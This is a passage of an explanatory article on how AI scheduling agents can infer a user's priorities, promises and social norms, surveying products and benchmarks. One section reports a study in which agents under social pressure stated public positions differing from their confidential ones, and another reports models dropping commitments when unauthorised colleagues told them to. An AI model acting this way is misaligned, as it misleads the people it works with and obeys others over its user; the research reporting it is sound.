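# How AI agents can follow a user's intent when coordinating with other people

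## What the agent is asked to do, and why the request does not settle it

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for a person, such as sending messages, changing a calendar or booking a table. Today it usually runs on a large language model. The person it acts for is its user, whom economists and lawyers call the "principal". Anyone else it deals with, directly or through their own agent, is an other party. A coordination task is one that succeeds only if several people settle on compatible actions. The standard example is agreeing on a time to meet, but inviting ten people to dinner and planning a trip for four friends are also coordination tasks.

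People hand over these tasks because they are tedious. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) cites an estimate from the scheduling company Doodle that arranging one business meeting takes each participant 26 to 30 minutes. A user can delegate the task in a line of text, but that line leaves out most of what the user cares about.

### Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev

Suppose Ana asks her agent to find an hour this week with Ben, her manager, and Chloe, a client in Chicago. Ana's office is in London, six hours ahead of Chicago, so her working day overlaps with Chloe's only in the London afternoon. The only hour Ben and Chloe both have free is Thursday at three o'clock London time. Ana has her weekly meeting with Dev, a junior colleague, at that time, and she has moved it twice.

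Computer scientists have studied meeting scheduling since the 1980s, often as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a program searches for values (here, a time) that meet a list of conditions. Ana's case is easy for such a program. It strikes out every working hour of the week when Ben or Chloe is busy, which leaves only Thursday at three. It then returns that time if somebody has labelled Dev's meeting as movable, or finds no solution if the meeting is labelled as fixed.

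A solver with soft constraints, which it may break for a penalty, can do a little better. It books the hour if *v* > *c*, where *v* is the value of meeting Ben and Chloe this week instead of next, and *c* is the displacement cost, meaning the burden on people when someone moves an entry in their calendar. The calendar contains neither number. A program that sets *c* to the same value for every entry treats moving Dev's meeting for the third time the same as moving a reminder to water the plants for the first time. Moving the meeting also burdens both Ana and Dev, so somebody has to decide how much Dev's part of *c* should count.

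Richer models help, but they don't fully settle what the user wants. Renting lists features a realistic model would need, including how much each person's attendance matters to each participant, who can stand in for whom, and whether a participant has the authority to reschedule existing commitments. Earlier formal models leave out some of this, for example by assuming that everyone's preferences are visible or that one central party decides. But even in Renting's list, the authority to reschedule is something a person either has or lacks. Ana has the authority to move Dev's meeting, but her agent still has to judge whether she would want to use it a third time.

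### What the request leaves open

It helps to separate several layers of intent, because the agent would have to look in different places for each.

The first layer is *hard constraints*, the conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. Ana's request gives some of them, namely an hour, this week, with Ben and Chloe. It leaves others unclear, such as whether seven in the morning would do for Chloe and whether Ben has to be there in person. Renting defines the problem as finding a time for the intended participants "or an acceptable subset thereof", and notes that the difficulty depends heavily on who decides which subset is acceptable. If Ana alone decides, and a deputy for Ben will do, the conflict with Dev may disappear.

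*Priorities among people* also matter, because they determine whose convenience gives way when the plan cannot suit everyone. Rank and revenue both count against Dev here. But an agent that ranks people by job title will choose wrongly in the week when Dev is about to give a first presentation to the board and needs Ana's help.

*Obligations* are easy to confuse with priorities. A social obligation is something the user owes another person because of a promise, a role, a past favour or a norm. A norm is a shared expectation about how people in a relationship or setting should behave. Ana may well rank Chloe above Dev and still owe Dev this hour, for example because she wrote "Thursday, I promise" when she moved their meeting the second time. That promise is in a message thread, not in her calendar. Even without a promise, most people would feel that two postponements make a third harder to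 justify.

*Manner and timing* cover the order of the messages, their tone and the number of reminders. Order matters because if the agent moves Dev first and Chloe then says no, Dev has lost the hour for nothing. If it writes to Chloe first, it offers her an hour that Ana does not yet have. Ana might prefer to ask Dev whether moving would be all right, which takes longer and gives Dev a chance to refuse.

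The last issue is *disclosure* of private information, meaning facts that only one party knows, such as the reason a slot is taken. Dev will probably want to know why the meeting moved again, and "a client needed the time" is an honest answer, but Ana may not want to give it. Chloe doesn't need to know that she displaced anyone. If the meeting with Dev is about a problem with Dev's work, its title alone could reveal too much to Ben.

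The layers also interact. An apology to Dev belongs to manner, but a good one gives a reason, and giving a reason is disclosure.

### Why mistakes are harder to repair

When an agent sorts a user's files badly, the user can reverse it and lose only ten minutes, but coordination tasks can't be undone this way. As Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *DoubleAgents*, a study of an agent for organising seminars, "you cannot unsend an email". If Ana's agent moves the meeting with Dev and Ana objects, putting it back means moving it a fourth time.

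The agent's mistakes also affect Dev, who never chose the agent and cannot change its settings. Ana has less reason to notice a mistake when it inconveniences Dev instead of her, and Dev, being junior, may accept the new time without objecting. Weeks can pass before Ana hears that Dev has concluded these meetings do not matter to her. By then the agent may have treated her silence as approval and moved Ana's meetings with other people too.

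*Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes an early field trial of Cal, an email scheduling assistant that followed up with people who did not reply. Users liked the follow-ups, but a job candidate whom one company hoped to hire complained to the recruiter that Cal was too pushy, and the recruiter had to smooth things over. Other users might not have found out when Cal annoyed someone. In the same trial, 14% of all requests never got an answer, and the paper gives no way to tell which invitees were busy or uninterested and which ones Cal had annoyed.

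### From rules to people to language models

Before Calendar.help, researchers had mostly tried to automate scheduling outright. Some built agents that negotiated time slots for their users, and from 2000 on, the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California let agents reschedule its own researchers' meetings. Cranshaw and colleagues thought the fully automatic systems had struggled to capture the nuances of what people want when they schedule. Commercial services of the mid-2010s, such as x.ai and Clara, combined software with human labour. Microsoft Research's Calendar.help did the same, and its designers published how it worked.

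When a user copied Cal into an email thread, Cal asked the invitee which of the user's free times would work, sent up to two reminders if there was no reply, and then sent the invitation. Cal had three tiers. Software carried out the steps it could do with confidence. Otherwise, a worker without special expertise handled the step as a small, self-contained question, such as how long the meeting should last. Anything that did not fit the workflow went to a scheduling expert, who saw the whole exchange and decided what to do.

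In the last and largest trial, from April to August 2016, 178 employees of a technology company made 1,894 requests, and 1,626 of these (86%, although the paper's text gives 82%) ended in a scheduled meeting. Software and non-expert workers completed 39% of the requests without an expert, and these took an average of 2.6 minutes of human work. The other 61% needed an expert at some point and took an average of 19.3 minutes. Experts most often stepped in because an invitee sent several replies or an unexpected one (32%), no proposed time suited everyone (27%), or an invitee did not reply (26%).

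These numbers show that the arrangement could produce meetings. They provide little evidence about Ana's problem because Cal largely avoided it. The ballots offered only hours that were free in the user's calendar, and the human experts handled rescheduling. Also, 84% of requests were for meetings of two people, and the trial included many recruiters from the company.

The meetings users chose not to delegate are more informative. They typically didn't use Cal for meetings with people senior to them. One man, whose job was to build a network of peers at other companies, worried that having an assistant would seem to place him above them, and sometimes called Cal his colleague. If Ana had followed this pattern, she would have written to Ben herself. Invitees saved less effort than organisers did because they still had to check the proposed times against their own calendars and reply by hand.

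In 2017, software could not reliably read scheduling requests. The team's hand-written rules extracted the right meeting time from only 39% of a sample of 994 requests. Language models have largely solved this problem. A single model can follow a long thread, work out what people are asking for and draft a reply in the user's own style, so one system now covers work that Cal spread over three tiers. It also makes the judgement calls that used to go to an expert. During a routine exchange, Cal told one Calendar.help user that her email signature contained a typo, which a person had noticed. With a present-day agent, no person checks the exchange unless the designer brings the user back in at the right moments.

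### What products do in late 2026

Microsoft introduced its Outlook calendar agent on 27 April 2026 through Frontier, a programme for experimental features. *Copilot in Outlook* (Sareen, 2026) announced the agent as a move beyond helping with "the task in front of you". The technology site Thurrott quotes the Outlook team's promise that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, "reschedules conflicts, and surfaces what matters most before you even ask". Much therefore depends on what the agent uses to decide what matters most.

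An agent gets some of its direction from standing instructions in plain language. The first example in Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot* is "Always accept meetings from my manager if my calendar is free". This gives the manager priority, but only when the meeting displaces nothing else. Copilot asks the user to approve the instruction once, then applies it unprompted. According to a Microsoft notice to administrators (2026), a history view lists what the agent accepted, followed, declined or deleted, and explains each action. The notice also says that the agent acts only on the signed-in user's calendar. Those actions can still affect other people. For example, one of Microsoft's sample requests, listed in Topedia's *Agentic Outlook Calendar capabilities in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, moves all of next week's one-to-one meetings with direct reports to Friday afternoon.

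A separate Outlook feature comes very close to Dev's case. Microsoft lets a user tick a box on any one-to-one meeting to have Copilot reschedule it when a conflict comes up. If Ana had ticked it for her meeting with Dev, booking Ben and Chloe on Thursday would have led Copilot to move Dev's meeting to the nearest available time within the days and hours she had marked as acceptable. Dev would have received an ordinary update, "as if you had changed the meeting time", with no sign that software had done it, and Ana would have found a note in her notifications pane.

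Copilot stops after five automatic moves, on the reasoning that the meeting is "probably not a priority". That will sometimes be right, but five moves are also consistent with a manager who values the meeting, keeps getting overruled by clients and owes her colleague more each time. The feature is more careful about refusals. If Dev declines the new time, Copilot stops managing the meeting, because a decline could mean "cancel" or "some other time".

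Early users report much more basic trouble. *The Sadly Unfulfilled Promise of the Outlook Calendar Agent*, from Office 365 IT Pros, describes asking the calendar agent to enter a plan of indoor cycling workouts. The agent put both of the first week's rides at the same time on Friday, and an explicit instruction not to double-book did not help. A commenter on Microsoft's post about automatic rescheduling had tried that feature three times without success. Two users' experiences are weak evidence about the product's general reliability. Still, the cycling plan involved no other people, so the agent failed on hard constraints before any question of priorities or obligations could arise.

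Google's equivalent started as Gemini Spark in May 2026 and became Tasks in October (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). Google made it free in six countries on 17 November (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*), and by 3 December Google said it was free in 190, excluding the UK and the EU (Kowalski, 2026, *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries*). BusinessGhana's *Gemini can now automate some multi step tasks on Android* also mentions ChatGPT's agent and a tool called OpenClaw, both of which can work with a calendar.

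Woodward's main example was a car repair. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that Gemini phoned the two nearest dealerships at the same time, waited on hold, booked an early Friday appointment that fitted Woodward's calendar and entered it there, all in under five minutes. It told the dealership straight away that it was an AI. Gemini was coordinating with people outside the user's own systems, which Outlook's agent does not attempt. But this kind of coordination is easy, because Woodward has no obligations to a dealership, nobody else's appointment had to move, and a business, unlike Dev, can opt out of such calls.

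Gemini can also act on meetings between colleagues. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, written before the name changed, lists answering invitations, changing meeting times, cancelling events and suggesting slots that fit everyone. As the main safeguard, Google designed the agent to ask for confirmation before it sends messages or modifies the user's data. Ana can therefore veto a change, but this is useful only if the prompt reminds her that it would be Dev's third move. Google also warns that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action, and it advises against delegating anything sensitive. Woodward concedes that testing has not eliminated all mistakes.

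Some organisations have begun to restrict AI agents. Steele notes that Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse assistant from shopping on its site and that United Airlines has announced limits on AI agents' access to its platform. *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, thinks health systems will have to block their patients' agents or build their own.

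## Representing relationships, norms and promises

Ana's calendar has no field for Ben's seniority, the two earlier postponements or her promise to Dev. An agent can store such facts only if someone has devised a way to write them down, and two research fields did this long before language models existed. Linguists who study politeness describe a relationship by how close two people are and how much power one has over the other. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs act and negotiate with one another, store promises as records that a program can check. An agent can use politeness theory to help word a message to Dev, and a record of Ana's promises to help check whether she is free to send it.

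### How carefully to word a request

In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) try to explain why people construct polite sentences in similar ways in very different languages. Their explanation starts from *face*, the public self-image a person wants to keep up. Positive face is the wish for other people's approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Moving Dev's meeting threatens both, since it disrupts Dev's afternoon and suggests that Dev's time matters little to Ana.

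Brown and Levinson weigh a face-threatening act by adding three quantities:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

*D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is the size of the imposition. The greater the weight, the more cautious the wording should be. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, sets out the speaker's five options. With Dev, the bluntest is a plain announcement ("We're meeting on Friday now"). Next comes an appeal to closeness ("Let's do Friday, so we have time for your slides"), then a request that leaves Dev room to refuse ("Could you possibly manage Friday?"), then a hint ("Thursday is getting very crowded"). The most cautious option is to say nothing and leave the meeting unchanged.

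Suppose Ben could free a different hour by moving one of his appointments, so Ana's agent can ask either Ben or Dev to give way. On scales from 1 to 5, a request to Ben might score 2 for distance, 4 for power and 3 for size, for a total of 9. A request to Dev might score 1, 1 and 3, for a total of 5. The agent should therefore word a request to Ben more carefully.

The formula applies to a request that the speaker has already decided to make, so the lower score is not a reason to move Dev. If an agent used *W* to decide whom to move, it would tend to move whoever had the least power over Ana, because power (*P*) is one of the three terms.

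The formula also has no term for the two earlier postponements. Counting them in *R*, on the grounds that a third postponement is a bigger imposition than a first, would only make the agent apologise more. Raising Dev's *R* from 3 to 5 would bring the total to 7, still below Ben's 9.

Another problem is where the scores come from. Lim, in *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s*, reviews Glick's complaint that Brown and Levinson relied on example sentences without their context and ranked the weight of acts by finding examples to fit. Lim concedes the point about context. On the ranking, Lim replies that Brown and Levinson never meant to calculate weights from their examples, and wanted only to show that speakers of three very different languages use the same strategies. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it leaves an agent's designer without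 a way to measure the scores, so Ben's 4 for power is a guess.

### Politeness in other cultures

Most of the criticism concerns the claim that the theory holds everywhere, and Japanese is the hardest case for it. Dimitrova-Galaczi cites the linguist Matsumoto, who pointed out that even "Today is Saturday" cannot be neutral in Japanese. The speaker has to choose an ending such as *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, and each implies a different relationship with the hearer. The speaker isn't asking for anything, so there is no imposition to soften, but the speaker must still acknowledge the hearer's position. Critics call this *discernment*, where the speaker follows a social rule instead of choosing a strategy. Gu made a similar argument about Chinese, and Nwoye described a group face among Igbo speakers in addition to the individual's.

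The same wording can also have different effects in different cultures. Lim cites Wierzbicka's observation that a Polish speaker would take the English-style "would you like to have dinner tonight?" as a genuine question, not an invitation. According to a study by Obeng, a long softening preamble makes a superior's request to a junior sound sarcastic among Akan speakers in Ghana. In that setting, an agent that had raised *R* to 5 and apologised to Dev at length would have made matters worse.

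Defenders of the theory can answer some of this. The values of *D*, *P* and *R* may differ between societies, so the same formula can lead to different wording in Seoul and Chicago. Lim points to a 1990 study in which Holtgraves and Yang tested the theory on Korean and American respondents and found that most of its predictions held, with some irregularities. Both groups thought a request was more polite when its wording implied less of a burden on the hearer. For instance, they considered "May I ask you where Jordan Hall is?" more polite than "Would you tell me where Jordan Hall is?"

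Different values do not explain the Japanese sentence about Saturday, though. A better explanation is the compromise Dimitrova-Galaczi favours, that every language has both obligatory and strategic politeness, in different proportions. An agent built on this view would treat titles and honorifics as fixed rules for each language and use something like the formula only where the speaker has a choice. It would also have to update its scores, because Ana's distance from Dev may be 1 today and 2 after another postponement. Brown (2017), in *Politeness and impoliteness*, describes how researchers have moved towards studying politeness as something people negotiate while they interact.

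### Promises as records

In the 1990s Cristiano Castelfranchi and Munindar Singh developed the idea of a social commitment, which one party owes to another, as distinct from an intention that an agent merely has. The usual notation is

C(debtor, creditor, condition, content)

and it means that the debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the content if the condition holds. Ana's promise becomes C(Ana, Dev, Dev is at work on Thursday, Ana and Dev meet at three). Six operations change such a record.

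| Operation | Who performs it | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment begins | Ana writes "Thursday, I promise" |
| Discharge | Debtor | The debtor does what the commitment requires | Ana and Dev meet on Thursday |
| Cancel | Debtor | The debtor withdraws | Ana moves the meeting without asking |
| Release | Creditor | The creditor lets the debtor off | Dev says Friday would be fine |
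| Delegate | Debtor | Somebody else becomes the debtor | A colleague of Ana's agrees to meet Dev instead |
| Assign | Creditor | Somebody else becomes the creditor | Dev gives the hour to another junior who needs Ana's help |

If the agent keeps old records as well as open ones, it has the history that the politeness formula leaves out. It can also distinguish events that look identical in a calendar. If Dev asked for the first postponement because of a dentist's appointment, Dev released Ana from the commitment and she let nobody down. If Ana imposed both changes, the log shows two cancellations by her.

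The condition is useful when the agent negotiates with several people at once. Suppose it writes to Chloe, "If Ben can make it, Ana will meet you on Thursday at three." That creates C(Ana, Chloe, Ben can make it, Ana meets Chloe at three). Once Ben accepts, Ana is committed to two people for the same hour. A program can compare the new record with the one for Dev and detect this clash before it sends the message.

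It can also work out that it should ask Dev next, because the open record names Dev as creditor. Ben's rank is irrelevant because he is not a party to the promise, although an organisation could adopt a rule that lets managers release their staff from some commitments. This improves on scoring relationships, which would have led the agent to look for the person it could most easily inconvenience.

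Other researchers have extended the idea to monitoring and delegation. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) presents a method for judging from a party's actions whether it is still working towards what it promised. Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, represent obligations, permissions and prohibitions as tokens that agents and people can hold. The system records every delegation of an obligation, so anyone can trace it back to the person responsible. Ana remains responsible for whatever her agent agrees to.

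### Conflicting and unrecorded obligations

Commitment records can show that two promises conflict, but not which one should give way. If Ana has also told Ben, "I'll set up the client meeting this week", she can't keep that promise without breaking the one she made to Dev. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on how institutions make rules, lists conflicting commitments among the problems that researchers have addressed formally. It also describes breaking a commitment as harmful because the creditor has come to expect the result and the debtor knows it. Dev, for example, may have turned down something else to keep Thursday free. The four-part record has no field for that harm, so the agent needs another way to settle the conflict, such as priorities learned from Ana's past decisions or a plain-language policy that she has approved.

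A release often removes the need to rank the two promises. If Dev is happy to meet on Friday, they no longer conflict. But because Dev is the junior, the record could also show a release that Dev resented giving.

Unstated obligations are harder to represent. If Dev once stayed late to finish Ana's report, Ana owes Dev something, but the log contains no promise from Ana. Singh's kind of record suits promises, which have definite content and are made at a definite time, but it handles favours poorly because nobody can say exactly what would repay one.

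Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, come to a similar judgement. They think commitment models capture what agents owe to and expect from one another, but need too much surrounding detail to serve as a minimal starting point. Rules about norms make duties explicit but give little guidance on style or open-ended situations. They propose a persona description, a structured text with fields for the agent's role, values, boundaries, relationships and commitments. Part of it stays stable, and part changes as relationships do. Its main advantage is that a language model can read it directly. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and they accept that a persona also needs separate stores for norms and commitments.

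Language models offer a new way to handle unrecorded obligations. A model can read Ana's message threads, so nobody has to enter her promises by hand, and it has been trained on a lot of text about what people expect from one another. Whether this is enough depends on two abilities, keeping track of a promise and noticing an unstated norm, which researchers have tested separately.

### Can models keep track of a promise?

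*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the commitment formalism to a simulated office chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks a shared assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. A later message cancels the request, either directly or through a hint or second-hand report. The sender may be Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot. The creditor rule lets only Alice or somebody she has authorised release the assistant, unless the organisation's policy gives that power to others. The researchers built 1,440 such episodes and reported results for the 1,080 they had not used to tune the prompts.

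A model can err by carrying out a promise after Alice has cancelled it, or by dropping one because someone with no right to cancel it said to. Among six models, the type of error varied roughly with size. The small Qwen3.5-9B still acted in 69% of runs after Alice cancelled directly. It would reply that it understood, then book the room a few turns later. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol never made that mistake. But without a policy, it dropped the promise in 83% of runs when an ordinary colleague told it to, and in every run when the manager did. It also failed to carry out 17% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, so obedience does not account for every dropped promise.

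A one-paragraph policy stating who may cancel a promise raised gpt-6.1-sol's accuracy from 50% to 81%. The policy barely helped the small models that kept acting on cancelled promises, and gpt-6-luna, a mid-range model, acted on them more often with the policy (49% of runs) than without it (21%).

Wei and colleagues then tried supplying the record itself, at first listing the open promise and its creditor but not whether anyone had since released it. With this record, Gemma-4-12B carried out released promises in 74% of runs, compared with 53% without it, presumably because the record still described the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. Adding a line for the release reduced this to 32%. So a record that correctly states who owes what to whom can do harm if nobody updates the promise's status.

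In a final experiment, the models kept their own ledgers, and four of the five almost entirely stopped acting on released promises. Without the policy, however, the models also logged releases from people who had no right to give them, in 42% to 85% of runs. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna reached 83% accuracy, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other four models gained between 4 and 10 percentage points, which the study could not distinguish from chance.

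A message from Ben saying "just move Dev" would be worrying for Ana, because several of these models would probably have complied. The evidence is indirect, since the study's conversations were scripted and the assistant made the promises itself, whereas Ana made hers. The researchers also entered the original promise in each ledger, so they did not test whether a model would find "Thursday, I promise" in a three-week-old thread and recognise it as something to record.

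### Can models notice an unstated norm?

The modern line of tests began with *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023), in which language models played characters with private goals in situations such as bargaining or persuading a friend, sometimes opposite a human player. GPT-4 or a person scored each character on seven dimensions, which *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) lists as believability, relationship, knowledge, keeping secrets, social rules, financial benefit and goal completion. *SOTOPIA* found significant differences between models and a subset of situations that were hard for all of them. HICO-Bench, a later test of coordination, adapts *SOTOPIA*'s situations.

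The scoring can reward a character for breaking norms. According to *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), goal completion is scored from 0 to 10, social rules are scored from −10 to 0, and the overall score is the plain average of all seven dimensions. A character who loses two points for breaking a norm but gains three on its goal therefore gets a higher overall score, other things being equal. An agent trained on that average would learn to break norms when it gains more points than it loses.

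Each SOTOPIA episode stood alone, so the benchmark couldn't test how agents handle a shared history. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) linked episodes into long series. Agents with a simple memory of earlier episodes got worse at reaching their goals over the series, while human players did consistently well. CASA, a 2024 benchmark, tested whether web agents noticed when a shopping request or forum discussion broke a cultural or social norm. The models did much better when answering questions about norms than when acting as agents on a website.

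Whether an agent knows a norm when asked thus poorly predicts whether it will follow that norm during a task. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests for this gap, using 550 simulated everyday scenes in which an agent can reach the same goal in a considerate or an inconsiderate way. The researchers keep the scene fixed and add guidance about the norm step by step, which shows whether the agent behaves well unprompted or only after a reminder.

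A model could have learned norms like these from its training text. Ana's situation also involves local norms that no training text contains, such as whether people in her team apologise for moving a meeting or just move it. Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, tested models on such norms with invented group chats. In some chats, for example, friends answer bad news with a practical next step and never with sympathy. The model reads a conversation in which the others follow the hidden norm, then writes one reply to a message where the norm applies. The researchers kept only the 38 scenarios in which a standard assistant's default reply had broken the norm. They ran eight models under four prompts, three times each.

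With an ordinary prompt, the models followed the norm in 33.2% of scenarios on average, judged by the majority of the three replies. Asking them to fit in with the group's tone and habits made little difference (32.2%). Telling them that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm raised the average to 46.1%, but the gain was very uneven. Claude Fable 5 went from 47.4% to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 37% to 84.2%, while GPT-5.5 hardly changed and Mistral Medium 3.1 dropped by 10.5 points. Gemini's narrow lead is weak evidence that it is better, because a preview version of the same model was the judge. The large gains within the two best models are more informative. These models could evidently work out the norm, but in many cases didn't until the prompt suggested looking for one, and an agent's designer can easily add that suggestion.

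*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses deliberately arbitrary norms, so general knowledge of manners does not help. An agent enters a simulated place such as a café, where five to nine others already follow a hidden rule, such as queuing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red cross that everybody can see. The agent has 200 steps to work out the rule from its own crosses and from what happens to the others. The researchers then freeze its conclusion and test it in 300 new episodes covering 50 norms, half of them in a layout it has not seen before. The agent succeeds only if it finishes its errand without breaking the rule, and the shortest route always breaks it.

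The best language model succeeded in 55.3% of episodes. Models sometimes corrected themselves after receiving a cross, but they made little use of other people's behaviour or other people's crosses. Training improved their overall performance somewhat but barely reduced this weakness. A grid of cells is very different from an office, so the result may not carry over. If it does, an agent like Ana's, which can see years of other people's messages but rarely hears a complaint about its own, would learn Dev's limits mainly by overstepping them.

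LoSoNA and NormGym each test models on one hidden norm at a time. *ZenGen* (2026) argues that a good test must also make models balance competing norms within a relationship. Ana's problem requires this kind of balancing.

### When a described relationship changes what an agent says

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about telling an agent more about the user's relationships. In the study, pairs of agents discussed whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Each agent's role inclined it towards one side. In some runs, the prompt also gave the first agent a reason to keep the second one happy, such as a past favour or a future grant application that depended on the other's support. Nobody instructed the agents to agree or to win.

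At every turn the first agent gave its position twice, once publicly to the other agent and once in an answer that the prompt described as confidential. The study covered ten models in 750 runs. With only the basic roles in the prompt, the first agent's public and confidential positions differed in 2.8% of turns. When the prompt gave disagreement negative social consequences, they differed in 39.9%. With extra background that supported the agent's original position, they differed in only 0.5%, so prompt length did not cause the increase. One agent explained confidentially that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still considered the evidence for the promotion insufficient.

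Under this pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave different answers in more than 90% of turns, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 9%. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the confidential answer as the model's true belief, because it is only another output, given in response to a different description of the audience. The agents played people with their own interests and did not represent a user.

Still, the background that shifted their answers consisted of debts, favours and dependence on somebody senior, the same facts Ana would give an agent to help it respect her obligations. If her instructions mention that Ben backed her last promotion, she may want the agent to write to him more warmly, but she probably doesn't want it to agree to a time she would have refused.

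## Learning the user's priorities from past decisions

Ana would not have to describe her relationships if her agent could work out her priorities from her past decisions. Her calendar contains years of them. Whenever two meetings clashed and she kept one, she showed which she preferred. Invitations that clashed with nothing are much less informative. If Ana accepts a call with Chloe on an empty afternoon, her agent learns only that she prefers the call to a free hour.

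A simple way to use the comparisons is to score each meeting by adding up weights for its features, such as a client attending or a deadline falling that day. When Ana moves Dev's meeting to make room for Chloe's, the agent adjusts the weights so that Chloe's meeting scores higher than Dev's. After enough clashes, the agent can predict which meeting Ana will prioritize in a new clash. Moving a meeting should count as weaker evidence of low priority than declining it, because someone who moves a meeting still wants it to take place.

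It can be hard to tell which feature of a past decision mattered, because features often occur together. If Ben attended every client meeting that displaced Dev, Ana's record fits the rules "client meetings take priority" and "Ben takes priority" equally well. Both rules lead to the same decision this Thursday, because Ben and Chloe will both be there. But once Ben wants Dev's hour for something internal, the agent will need to know which rule is right.

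### Early systems

*Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes Calendar Apprentice, one of the first systems of this kind. It learned decision trees, which are branching series of questions about a meeting, from the entries in a working calendar. In *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, Blum later achieved better accuracy and speed than the trees with two simpler methods that adjust the weights of many small predictors after each outcome. Blum also examined concept drift, where a user's preferences change and old examples become misleading. *Deploying a Personalized Time Management Agent* (2006) describes PTIME, a scheduler designed to learn unobtrusively while respecting the user's authority and privacy.

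These systems relied on features that their designers had defined by hand. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Learning User Preferences and Understanding Calendar Contexts for Event Scheduling*, instead trained a neural network on 593,207 raw Google Calendar events from 859 users. The network used an event's title and length, the user's identity and the rest of the week's entries to predict which of the week's 168 hours the user had chosen. It got the exact hour right 6.0% of the time, and its top five guesses included the right hour 21.6% of the time. Random guessing would get the exact hour right 0.6% of the time, and the best of the simpler methods did so 4.5% of the time. Matching the exact hour is a strict test, since Ana may be equally happy to meet at ten or eleven.

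More importantly for Ana, the network learned when people like to meet, but not whose meeting takes priority when two overlap. Kim and colleagues kept only one event from each overlapping set when they cleaned the data, so no clashes remained. For group meetings, they added up the attendees' predicted preferences with equal weight, so Ben, Chloe and Dev would all count the same.

Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *I Want It That Way*, instead let users state their preferences as they went along. Their system, MeetMate, combined a language model with a constraint solver. If the user types that she wants a break between meetings, the language model turns this into a function that the solver can check. The solver then finds the best time, and the user accepts it or adds another preference. Combining the two made sense because solvers can't read requests and the language models of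 the time were unreliable at the search. However, MeetMate considered only the organiser's preferences, and the organiser had to state them for each meeting. An agent that learned from past decisions would save her that work.

### A test built from clashes

*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces CalConflictBench, which tests whether language models can learn a user's priorities from how the user resolves calendar clashes. The users are synthetic. To make them plausible, the researchers interviewed people in research and technology, studied anonymized real calendars, and wrote a profile for each role, such as lab head, doctoral student or chief executive. Each profile lists the role's regular meetings, the usual reasons for clashes, and a set of priority principles, such as putting urgent deadlines first. Each principle has a weight and a condition that triggers it. The models never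 see the principles and have to infer them.

A script fills each user's calendar with a year of regular meetings, and a generator then adds conflicts. The generator picks a regular meeting and labels it "accepted" or "declined". If the label is "accepted", it adds lower-priority meetings at the same time. If the label is "declined", it adds one meeting that ranks higher under a principle, along with some lower-priority ones. Each conflict therefore has exactly one right answer. Two annotators checked each conflict independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

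In one example, James Carter, a doctoral student, has five meetings that start within eight minutes of one another. The right choice is a short equipment calibration check with a postdoctoral researcher, because missing it could spoil experimental data. A model that always favoured the most senior person would get this wrong, because the head of the lab will attend one of the other meetings, a planning meeting. The check ends five minutes before the planning meeting does, so a real student might go to both, but the test requires the model to accept one meeting and decline the rest.

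The main test covers ten users with 104 clashes each. In every round, the model receives the organisation chart, the user's calendar, up to 20 earlier clashes and how the user resolved them, and the two to five events (depending on the setting) that now overlap. The model ranks the overlapping events and accepts one. The user's actual decision is then added to the history, so the model has a chance to learn from its mistakes.

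Li and colleagues use three measures. The *error rate* is the share of rounds in which the model accepted the wrong event. The *error reduction rate* compares the error rate in the first quarter of the year with that in the last:

error reduction rate = (first-quarter error − last-quarter error) / first-quarter error

A model with ten mistakes in its first 26 rounds and five in its last 26 would score 0.5, and a model that got worse would score below zero. *Optimal rank distance* (ORD) gives partial credit for the ranking:

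ORD = 1 − *p* / (*M* − 1)

Here *M* is the number of events and *p* is the number of events the model ranked above the right one. If the right event comes second of five, *p* is 1 and the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The score is 1 when the right event is ranked first and 0 when it is ranked last, so higher is better, even though the metric is called a distance.

### What the models learned

With five events per round, choosing at random would be wrong 80% of the time. GPT-5 was wrong 35% of the time, or about 36 wrong meetings per user over the 104 rounds. Qwen3-30B-Think, an open model, did equally well, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong 38% of the time.

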